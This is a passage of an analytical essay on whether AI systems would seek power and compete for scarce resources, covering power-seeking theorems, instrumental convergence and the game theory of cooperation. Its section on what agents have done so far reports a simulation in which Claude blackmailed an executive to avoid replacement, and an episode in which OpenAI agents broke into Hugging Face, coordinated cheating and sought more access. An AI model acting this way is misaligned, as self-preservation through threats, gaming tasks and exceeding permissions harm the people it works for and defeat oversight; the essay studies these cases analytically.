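In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace such stories with proofs. They use a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent in a world that lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Having money increases power in this sense, and being locked in a room reduces it.

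*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the reasoning with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in four, so going right is best twice as often as going left. With a hundred fruits, death would get the highest value in only one case in 101. Pac-Man gets no reward for being alive, but he has to stay alive to reach the fruit.

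The general theorems work in the same way. Suppose the possibilities that open up after one action include a copy of those that open up after another, plus some extra ones. If the numbers in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, then, under certain conditions, the action with more possibilities is optimal for most of the shuffled versions. An agent that is switched off can't reach any other state, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, at least for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future.

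These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe, and the world must have the right symmetries. The claims about "most" reward functions also count every shuffled reward function equally, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose and usually try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge all this. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", and say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking takes power away from others.

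Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. They require only that it be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can change what it pursues. Suppose Pac-Man can end up at a ghost or at either of two pieces of fruit. If every setting that leads him to the ghost has two counterparts that lead him to fruit, most settings lead to fruit. AI systems that people can direct at many tasks are plausibly retargetable. But an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also "seeks power" by this definition, because two of them are fruit. The term therefore implies much less about an agent's character than it seems to.

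An option that gives an agent more power is not always better for most goals, so the theorems are not true merely by definition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one route scores higher on power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is better for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, since we often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If he is right, the theorems are more useful for predicting the behavior of a superintelligence than that of a human-level system.

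### How much follows from rationality alone?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. He then asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew that it was rational but nothing about its desires. He models those desires by assigning a random value to every complete way the world might go. In any single choice between two actions, such as taking a hospital's computers or leaving them alone, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

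Gallow does find three biases in more complicated decisions. An agent with random desires tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, actions that leave it more choices later and, in many situations, actions that preserve its present desires. Suppose it is offered a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends when it accepts one. The chance that it likes the first prize best is only one in five, so it will probably wait. But this bias is not a wish to survive. The same agent would probably choose Russian roulette over a safe option if the safe option ended the game and each round of roulette brought another choice.

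This is a strong objection to deriving a desire for resources from rationality alone, but it matters less for the systems people actually build. Agents usually gather resources to use them later, so the result about single choices leaves out the main case. Companies also do not choose an AI's goals at random. An agent with random goals might value a world full of idle computers as highly as one in which they all run, but an agent built to prove theorems or make money would not. Gallow accepts that training a system for a task may well make it want to do that task, but he sets the point aside.

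Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, a theorem-proving system would not take the hospital's computers if it valued the hospital's work more than the 335 theorems it would gain by having them. Thorstad argues that predicting catastrophe requires showing that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He is right that the usual arguments do not establish this. But premise 3 denies that AI systems have any incentive to compete, and an incentive can be much milder than that, like Thorstad's own hope of being paid every month.

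### Systems that wait for instructions

Eric Drexler doubts that AI systems need lasting goals of their own. His essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, describes AI as a pool of abilities for people to divide up and combine. Unlike an animal, which must act to eat and continuously keep itself alive, an AI model can sit unused on a disk, be updated by engineers, and answer questions without starting anything itself. Drexler calls this "responsive agency". Such systems could carry out a large project without any of them needing a goal that outlasts its own task. Some could draft plans and others criticise them, people would choose a plan, and further systems would carry out its parts with limited budgets and permissions.

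Drexler accepts that the arguments for instrumental convergence are correct under their conditions, but he says people often forget that they apply only to systems that act on final goals. He also thinks his opponents have the harder task, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous, whereas he needs only one workable design that is not. That is a fair point about what is possible, but we can't infer from it which design companies will choose, and Drexler names profit maximisation by AI or corporations as one way that goal-directed systems could arise. Responsive systems would also leave their users' rivalries in place, including Ana's with Ben over the loading bay.

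In an essay for Human Progress about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Boudry argues that all AI goals should be conditional and limited in time. A system would pursue them only while it is running, and new instructions could always override them. He notes that no chess program resists being unplugged, even one move from checkmate, because its goal covers only the current game or even the current move. Designers might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero. He thinks a machine that sacrificed everything else to fetch a cup of coffee would be stupid by most standards.

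Boudry's chess program is indifferent to being switched off because it considers only the board. Omohundro's chess robot has the same goal of winning, but it also takes into account that someone could unplug it. The program's indifference is therefore weak evidence about agents that plan in the wider world. Boudry's rules would help more. But even if they worked perfectly and the theorem-proving system were indifferent to being switched off, it would still prove twice as many theorems a day with twenty computers as with ten, so it would still have a reason to acquire more. Its duty to follow new instructions could deal with that too, provided somebody noticed in time what it was acquiring.

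### Byrnes on imitation and ruthlessness

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that today's language models are not ruthless, but he expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. In his 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that random actions would never let an AI do something as difficult as building up a company over several years. The AI would need a way to find the right actions, and Byrnes thinks only two methods work in practice.

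One method is imitation, in which a system learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their abilities this way, from the first stage of training, when they learn to predict human writing. Most people are not ruthless, so systems that imitate them are not ruthless either. The other method is consequentialism, in which a system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will bring it about. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, tends to produce this. Such a search does not exclude harmful actions by default. A system whose goal is to make a person happy may choose to drug them by force, and one taught that lying is bad may learn only that getting caught is bad. Boudry's penalty for resisting shutdown has the same weakness, because designers can penalise only the resistance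 they detect.

Byrnes's account also counters the evolutionary argument. He says evolution gave people the social instincts that stop them from being ruthless. If so, a machine that never evolved would lack those instincts, even if it also lacked an animal's aggression.

He expects developers to want more than imitation. Over thousands of years, humans invented science and industry with nobody to copy, and an AI that could do the same would be worth a fortune. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and doubts that they would develop new sciences. He therefore argues that developers will either add consequentialism to language models or replace them, and that the result will be ruthless by default in both cases.

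The division into two methods may be too neat. One reader replied that human inventors also pursue results but have social instincts, so a system that imitated them well enough might acquire both traits. Developers also increasingly train language models with reinforcement learning, which makes the models a mixture of the two kinds. Since Byrnes wrote in February, AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Either imitation can go further than he thought, or developers have already begun to add the kind of search he fears.

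### What AI agents have done so far

In a 2025 simulation, Anthropic's model Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company. It found out that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he backed down. Boudry calls the set-up "ham-fisted", since every detail pointed towards blackmail and sympathetic colleagues spoke of the shutdown as if a friend were facing execution. He says a language model placed in such a story will continue it. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting will to survive from the result, so the simulation does little to undermine his view of AI motives. But he concedes that playing a blackmailer can do the same damage as being one, and he would not give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account.

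Thorstad tested a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer supports Thorstad's claim that language models weigh more than one goal, and it fits Byrnes's view that they imitate decent people, but it shows only how a model talks about an imaginary case.

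Models with a real task to finish have behaved worse. The strongest evidence for convergence comes from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the episode with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had accidentally set tasks that no agent could complete legitimately. More than 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and some worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, described their attitude in an interview as "we should increase our capabilities, our knowledge, our freedom of action". Nothing in their instructions told them to do this. Some agents sacrificed their own working environments to pass information to others. This favours Omohundro and Bostrom over Boudry, because the agents sought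 resources without putting their own survival first. Still, it was one episode under odd conditions, and the agents may have learned the habit of gathering useful things from the human writing they were trained on.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that turned the whole planet into computers in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis has since been proved without this happening. That supports Drexler and Boudry's view, but only modestly, because a system that can finish its task with the computers it has gains little by taking more.

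### Which goals create an interest in resources?

Whether the theorem-proving system would try to get more computers depends on how its goal is worded. In each case below, it starts with ten computers, proves one theorem a day, and would need 15 days to acquire ten more computers.

| Goal | Interest in more computers | Interest in staying switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Prove as many theorems as possible this year | Strong | Strong |
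| Get as many theorems proved as possible this year, by any system | Strong | None, if an identical program takes over |
| Prove as many theorems as possible this week | None | Until the end of the week |
| Prove one particular theorem as soon as possible | None | Until the proof is finished |
| Be as certain as possible that one proof is correct | Strong | Strong |

Acquiring resources is useful only if enough time remains to use them. Suppose a system proves one theorem a day and could stop for 15 days to acquire computers that double its rate. Over *T* days, it would prove *T* theorems with its original computers, or 2 × (*T* − 15) if it first acquired more, so acquiring more helps only when *T* is above 30. A system with a short-term goal therefore has little reason to seek resources that are slow to obtain, though computers it could get in an hour would be useful even for a week's work.

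A goal that can be completed also limits what the system needs. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources would be irrational for this agent, because that would delay the milk. An open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, has no stopping point, so extra computers keep helping, even if each one helps less than the one before.

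Some goals that look bounded can still give an agent a reason to keep using resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again to be a little more certain, then build better instruments and count once more. If using resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. It needs either a threshold for being certain enough or a downside to checking that outweighs the added certainty. A different problem arose in the OpenAI test, where each task had a definite end but the agents could not reach it legitimately, so they kept looking for anything that might help.

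Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for systems with short tasks that they can finish using what they already have, and least plausible for systems with long-term, open-ended goals. Engineers can choose to build the first kind, as Drexler and Boudry recommend, but the people who use such systems often have open-ended goals. Ana's scheduling system may only have to handle today's deliveries, and it may finish by noon. But she wants her firm to keep growing, so she will give the system a new task tomorrow, and it will compete for the loading bay again.

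## Would AI create enough abundance to make competition pointless?

An AI system with an open-ended goal has a reason to want more resources, but it would have little reason to fight for them if there were plenty for everybody. In the past, economies have grown too slowly for abundance to do much to discourage fighting. At 3.5% a year, output takes about 20 years to double, and seizing a neighbour's land can look quicker. Eric Drexler thinks AI could change this. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he considers two parties who expect their total resources to grow a thousandfold. He uses "Paretotopian" to describe futures in which almost everyone is better off and almost no one is worse off.

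### Fighting over a thousandfold gain

Suppose A and B each hold 0.5 units of resources. If the total stays at 1, whatever A gains, B loses. If the total grows by half, to 1.5, and A takes 90% of it, B ends up with 0.15, less than it started with. But if the total grows to 1,000 and A takes 90%, B still gets 100, or 200 times its original holding.

A also has less reason to be greedy. An equal split would take it from 0.5 to 500, and grabbing 90% would add 400 more. Drexler assumes that utility is logarithmic, so every doubling adds the same utility. Going from 0.5 to 500 therefore adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9, while going from 500 to 900 adds only ln(1.8), or about 0.6. Trying to take the extra 400 might also start a conflict in which A loses most of what it could have had.

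Suppose A can accept a safe 500 or fight for 900, and will keep only 0.5 if it loses. If *p* is its chance of winning, it does better by fighting when

*p* × ln(900) + (1 − *p*) × ln(0.5) > ln(500)

which requires *p* to be above ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1,800), or about 92%. An agent with linear utility, which values every unit equally, fights when *p* × 900 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 is more than 500. For that, *p* only has to be above about 56%.

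Growth makes the logarithmic agent more peaceful. If the total had grown only to 1.5, A would choose between a safe 0.75 and a fight for 1.35, and would fight if its chance of winning were above 41%. However, much of the difference comes from assuming that the loser misses out on the growth. If the loser kept a tenth of the 1,000 units, A would fight if its chance of winning were above 73%. The threshold would be the same with no growth, if the parties were fighting over 90% of a single unit, because a logarithmic agent cares only about the ratios between outcomes.

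Drexler's argument is therefore strongest if the parties settle the whole division in advance. He says they must face "what is in effect a single-step decision". Suppose instead that the thousandfold growth came as ten doublings and A considered each one separately. At the first doubling, A would choose between a safe 1 and a fight for 1.8, and would fight if its chance of winning were above 54%. The same would apply at every later doubling that began with equal holdings.

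### What shape would an AI's goals have?

*All About Concave and Convex Agents* sorts agents by the curve that relates their resources to their utility. Each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before to a concave agent, and more to a convex agent. The table shows the minimum chance of winning that various agents would need before giving up a safe 500 to fight for 900, if losing left them with 0.5.

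| Value of *x* units to the agent | Shape | Fights if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² | Convex | 31% |
| *x* | Linear | 56% |
| √*x* | Concave | 74% |
| ln(*x*) | Concave | 92% |
| 1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*) | Concave, with a ceiling | 99% |

Intelligence alone does not determine which row an AI belongs in. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes an AI that wants paperclips and values the millionth as much as the first. If each unit of resources makes the same number of paperclips, this AI is linear in resources. If it thought it had an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it prefer cooperation. The shape of an AI's utility function over resources also depends partly on the world. A system that wants to prove theorems would be concave in computers if it ran out of easy theorems, even if it valued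 every proof equally.

Forethought suggests that diminishing returns are a large part of the reason people rarely try to take over the world. Some of those diminishing returns come from having a body, since a person can eat only so much. An AI that didn't inherit animal needs from evolution would lack this reason to be content with a modest share, so it could be harder to satisfy.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested how OpenAI models treat risk by offering them a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. The last of these counts as risk-neutral on the test's scale. Newer models therefore looked more like the linear agent on this test.

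A second test used dollars and gave different results. Each gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times an average amount, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. To avoid the gamble, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8%. A logarithmic agent with no other money would give up about 13% at every scale, because it values the gamble at √(0.5 × 1.5), or 0.87, of the average. At the highest stakes, these four models were scattered around the logarithmic row of the table. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to linear at every scale.

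*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found some risk aversion in all six models it tested on choices between investment portfolios. But Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to distinguish disliking risk from having no use for more money, and they warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what an agent does when it can act. Ten million dollars is also worth far less than a share of the universe.

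Developers may be able to choose the shape. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports successfully training models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to be averse to risk, including in situations unlike those in training. Forethought wants companies to aim for the shape in the last row of the table. If *x* is in dollars, an AI of that kind would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything there is. Forethought admits that an AI that learned caution on small gambles might not stay cautious when it had a real chance to seize power, and nobody can safely test whether it would.

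An AI's attitude to risk may also matter less than its owner's. Forethought notes that hedge funds use bonuses to get cautious traders to take bigger risks with the fund's money, and that an owner could do the same with a cautious AI. If Ana is willing to risk her firm to win the whole street's business, she can instruct or pay her scheduling system to take that risk.

### Shortages in the middle of a boom

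AI's growth has so far increased the strain on the electricity supply. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, report that AI data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but their demand had been growing by about 15% a year. They calculate that if this growth continued, AI would use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050.

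Some technology firms and aerospace startups are already drafting plans for data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant and the machines would not depend on strained power grids or need large amounts of water for cooling. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of them.

These strains may ease as companies build more power plants, and Drexler is writing about a much larger expansion, so they do not refute him. But supply could grow very fast without catching up with demand, because cheaper and more capable AI gives people new uses for computers. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (2026) makes a related point, citing the economist Herbert Simon's observation that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. The rivals in Drexler's story would also have to agree on how to divide the abundance before it arrived, while they were still competing for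 scarce electricity.

### How far could growth go?

Even enormous resources run out quickly under steady exponential growth. Demand that grows at a rate *r* reaches *M* times its present level after ln(*M*) ÷ *r* years. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 8,600 times as much energy as people now use, so demand that grew at 3% a year would equal all of it in about 300 years (ln(8,600) is about 9.1). Nachtrieb and Smith calculate several such limits, and their figures imply the following times, in years from now.

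| Limit | 1% growth | 3% growth | 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | 910 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings Earth to the boiling point of water | 1,000 | 330 | 70 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 3,060 | 1,020 | 200 |
| Reaching enough new stars requires faster-than-light travel | 4,360 | 1,340 | 240 |

The last column exaggerates the danger because it applies a growth rate of 15% to all energy use. Data centres' energy use is growing at about that rate, but it makes up less than 0.3% of the world's total. Still, starting from data centres alone would delay each limit by only about 40 years.

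The heat limit would apply even if fuel were free. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space, and it can radiate more only by getting warmer. This warming would threaten life long before the oceans boiled. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that energy use growing at about 1% a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from its star or from the planet itself.

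Leaving Earth postpones these limits but does not remove them. After *t* years, no ship can have gone further than *t* light years, so the space within reach is at most a sphere whose volume grows with *t*³. Its growth rate is 3/*t* a year, which is 3% in year 100 but only 0.3% in year 1,000. Demand that grows at a steady percentage rate, however low, must eventually exceed what the sphere can supply. At 3% a year, demand becomes about ten trillion times as large between year 1,000 and year 2,000, while the sphere becomes only eight times as large. The same reasoning applies to populations, and *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that colonists cannot multiply exponentially forever, since each takes up space.

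Sustaining today's economic growth for thousands of years would require an implausible amount of value per atom, even if value could perhaps keep growing without more energy or matter, since a good song needs no more atoms than a bad one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and ten thousand years of this would multiply it by 10²⁰⁰, but our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Karnofsky argued that about 8,200 more years of growth at today's rate would require each atom to support several economies the size of today's. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, he replies to readers who expect creativity to make this possible.

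Thinking also uses energy. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, *kT* ln(2), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far less than today's chips use. All the sunlight reaching Earth could power at most about 6 × 10³⁷ erasures a second at that temperature. Colder computers would need less energy per erasure. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle avoid most of this energy use, but they would still need matter for storage.

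None of this rules out Drexler's thousandfold growth. Even if energy use also rose a thousandfold, it would equal only about 12% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if the energy came from fusion plants on the ground, Nachtrieb and Smith's heat equation implies that the planet would warm by about 10°C, so A and B would have to divide the right to release heat. Once growth stopped, the total would be fixed again, with 500 units each. If an agent with logarithmic utility would have 900 units after winning a fight and 100 after losing, it would fight only if its chance of winning exceeded 73%, the same threshold as before the boom.

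### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Some things stay scarce no matter how rich everyone becomes. Economists call a good positional when its value depends on having more of it, or a better one, than other people. For example, only one firm can be the largest. If Ana and Ben both became a thousand times richer, still only one of them could make the first delivery of the morning.

Suppose A cares about its share of the total instead of the amount it holds. Fighting would raise its share of the thousandfold total from half to nine tenths if it wins, and cut it to almost nothing if it loses. If A values each percentage point equally, it fights when its chance of winning is above 56%, just like the linear agent. If it cares only about finishing ahead of B, and counts a tie as half a win, it fights when that chance is above 50%.

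Drexler accepts that status could limit the agreement he hopes for, but he thinks enough wealth would reduce the problem. In a 2018 talk, he imagined a world that eliminated poverty without changing anyone's rank. The billionaires would build starships, and the poorest people would have "only" orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who want comfort and are happy to keep their current rank, but not anyone who wants to move up. Drexler also concedes that a desire for power over others "remains problematic".

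Security is a more serious problem, because even an agent that doesn't care about status may need it. Suppose A and B start with equal resources, and A's grow by 50% a year while B's grow by 40%. After 20 years, B is more than 800 times richer than it was at the start, but A is about four times as rich as B. If A could use that lead to overpower B, then B had a reason to slow A down years earlier, even though B was also getting richer.

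Drexler's solution is to give each party weapons and inspection systems that protect it without threatening anyone else, so that a richer neighbour would not be dangerous. He says such stability is possible even when resources are very unequal, but he leaves the details for another time. Without such defences, abundance could make rivals more nervous, since fast growth can turn a small advantage into a decisive one within years.

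### The race for unclaimed territory

Space contains more than anyone could use for a very long time, but each piece of it can have only one first owner. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what colonists would do if whoever reached a star system first could keep it. In the model, ships called "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there, and then launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, which would be hard to do against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

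Hanson shows that colonists at the front of the expansion would trade all their spare growth for speed. If each colony there could found two new colonies on average, some colonists could pull ahead by leaving earlier or flying further, even though they would have fewer surviving descendants. Those descendants would become the new front, and the process would repeat until each colony founded only one new colony on average. A colony that launched 1,000 seeds would then lose an average of 999.

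Colonists may begin with many different values, but those at the front of the expansion would eventually be the ones who care most about staying there. They would pass by vast resources without stopping to build lasting civilisations or collect most of a star's light, because such projects take too long and wouldn't help them reach the next star first. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

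Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and no observation has confirmed his model. It assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonists have varied values and the freedom to act on them, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine who leads. He also leaves out slower colonists with different preferences, who might settle territory the first wave passed by. If most useful territory is behind the front, they may lose little by not being first.

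The most important assumption here is that nobody coordinates the colonists. In later work, Hanson (2008) writes that our descendants' behaviour on the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era". A treaty that divided the stars in advance would remove the reward for arriving first, if everyone expected it to hold. But the parties would have to agree on it and find a way to enforce it before the first ships left, because anyone sent to stop a cheat would be chasing a ship with a head start, travelling at close to the speed of light.

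## When do rational agents cooperate over scarce resources?

A treaty dividing the stars would fail if each party did better by breaking it, and Ana and Ben's timetable for the loading bay has the same weakness. On any single morning, going early earns Ana more whatever Ben does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Smarter owners may see this sooner, but the equilibrium would be the same. They could change the game, for instance by finding room for a second van, but that would remove the scarcity without solving the problem of how to share a scarce resource.

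Two copies of one scheduling model may cooperate if each expects the other to reason as it does. Suppose Ana's copy believes that Ben's will make the same choice with probability *s*. Keeping to the timetable then has an expected value of 3*s*, and going early has one of *s* + 5(1 − *s*), so keeping to it is better when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, because the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it could reduce conflict between AI agents, which may often face others built on the same chatbot. Opponents reply that one copy's choice does not cause the other's, so Ana's copy still gets more by going early whatever Ben's copy does. Two equally intelligent agents could disagree about which side is right.

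*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proves that agents of a certain kind can learn to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whereas some standard learning rules always lead to defection. But the same theorem allows these agents to settle on any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, so it doesn't show that cooperation is likely.

### When the game repeats

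Ana and Ben meet every morning, so each has future earnings to lose. Suppose both follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each keeps to the timetable until the other goes early, and then goes early every day after that. Let δ (delta) be the weight Ana gives to tomorrow's earnings compared with today's. It is lower if she is impatient or thinks the arrangement may end. If there is a 10% chance each day that the street will close for good, even a perfectly patient owner has a δ of 0.9.

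By keeping to the timetable, Ana gets 3 every morning, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ) to her today. By going early, she gets 5 today and 1 every morning afterwards, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the timetable is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The top of the fraction is what Ana gains on the day she cheats, and the bottom is the difference between what she gets from cheating successfully and what she gets when she is punished. With a δ of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 to her and cheating is worth 14.

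This result supports premise 4 because it doesn't depend on kindness or kinship. Two selfish agents can share a scarce resource if they care enough about the future, and an AI system that expects to run for centuries might care more than any person does.

However, Ana also has to believe that Ben will cooperate. If she thinks there is an even chance that he will go early every morning whatever she does, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled laboratory data on 2,415 people from 15 papers to see how well such thresholds predict behaviour. By their fifteenth repeated game, 53% of participants cooperated in the opening round when cooperation was an equilibrium, and 17% did when it wasn't. When the game also met the stricter threshold, 63% cooperated, so more than a third still defected even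 though cooperation was fairly safe.

Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% would increase cooperation among beginners from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth game, the same change would increase it from 20% to 81%, so experienced players followed their incentives more closely. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played against robots, those with higher cognitive ability tended to make fewer mistakes, while other traits predicted a lasting bias towards cooperation. If AI systems are similar, more intelligent ones will follow their incentives more closely, whether those incentives favour sharing resources or seizing them.

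### The folk theorem

Game theorists have known since the 1950s that repetition makes cooperation possible. They called this result the folk theorem because nobody had published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a precise version. If a game repeats without end and the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, provided it gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. For Ana and Ben that minimum is 1, because each can always go early. With two players, the result holds even if both ignore threats that would be irrational to carry out.

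"Any" includes a great deal. All four of the arrangements below are equilibria if Ana and Ben are patient enough.

| Arrangement | Ana's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always keep to the timetable | 3 | 3 |
| Both keep to it two mornings in five, and Ben takes the bay unopposed on the other three | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Both keep to it one morning in ten and race on the other nine | 1.2 | 1.2 |
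| Both race every morning | 1 | 1 |

Ana puts up with the second arrangement because refusing would leave her with 1. It is stable and fairly efficient, but Ben dominates it, so it is not cooperative control. The third wastes most of what the bay could earn them. The folk theorem allows many equilibria, an abundance that the economist Jean Tirole, quoted by Dal Bó and Fréchette, called "an embarrassment of riches". Supporting premise 4 requires a reason to expect an arrangement like the first, and the theorem does not provide one.

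Equilibrium selection is the problem of choosing among several possible equilibria. Evolutionary game theory offers some hope for cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite several proofs that, under certain conditions, only cooperative strategies are stable against invasion by other strategies. But these results depend on selection pressure, which, according to the original argument, AI systems have escaped.

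### How repeated cooperation breaks down

Suppose Ana and Ben know that the street will close after 100 mornings. On the last one, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both go early. Since nothing they do on the 99th morning can change that, they both go early then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier morning. Fudenberg and Maskin confirm that defecting every time is the only equilibrium of the repeated dilemma when its end is fixed and known. They also note that people often cooperate in long games with a known end. One explanation is that if Ana thinks Ben might cooperate even when it isn't in his interest, Ben benefits from keeping up that reputation. An AI agent faces the same problem if it knows when its operators will retire it, unless it cares what happens to its owner or successor afterwards.

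Mistakes can also end cooperation. If there is a 1% chance each morning that one van wrongly appears to have gone early, grim trigger has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 mornings (0.99¹⁰⁰). A shorter punishment works better. With a δ of 0.9, if the owners race for two mornings and then return to the timetable, a cheat loses 3.42 (2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81), which is more than the 2 gained by cheating. The owners still lose something whenever they punish an innocent mistake, but the arrangement survives.

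Players may also be unable to see who cheated. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that patient players can still cooperate if what they see lets them distinguish, at least statistically, one player's cheating from another's. This is easy enough with two vans, but harder when thousands of agents use the same network and notice only that it has slowed down.

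Finally, the calculation assumes that Ben will stay in business. Suppose Ana can try to drive him out. If she succeeds, she has the bay to herself and earns 5 a morning. If she fails, they race forever and she earns 1. Trying is better than sharing when her chance of success is above one half, however patient she is. Patience can even make driving him out more attractive. If a price war would certainly ruin Ben but cost Ana 40 at the start, it would gain her 2 every morning from then on, so it would be worthwhile only if she were patient enough to have a δ above 0.95. The folk theorem supports sharing between agents that cannot get rid of each other, but a superintelligence with a large enough lead may be able to get rid of its rivals.

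### Ten users of one reservoir

Suppose ten data centres, each managed by a different AI system, draw cooling water from one reservoir. Each can take an extra unit, which brings it a benefit of 1 but makes the reservoir refill more slowly, causing a loss of 2 that the ten share equally. A data centre that takes the unit therefore gains 0.8 after its 0.2 share of the loss, whatever the others do.

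| Number taking extra | Each taker gets | Each non-taker gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −4 |
| 9 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −9 |
| 10 | −1 | – | −10 |

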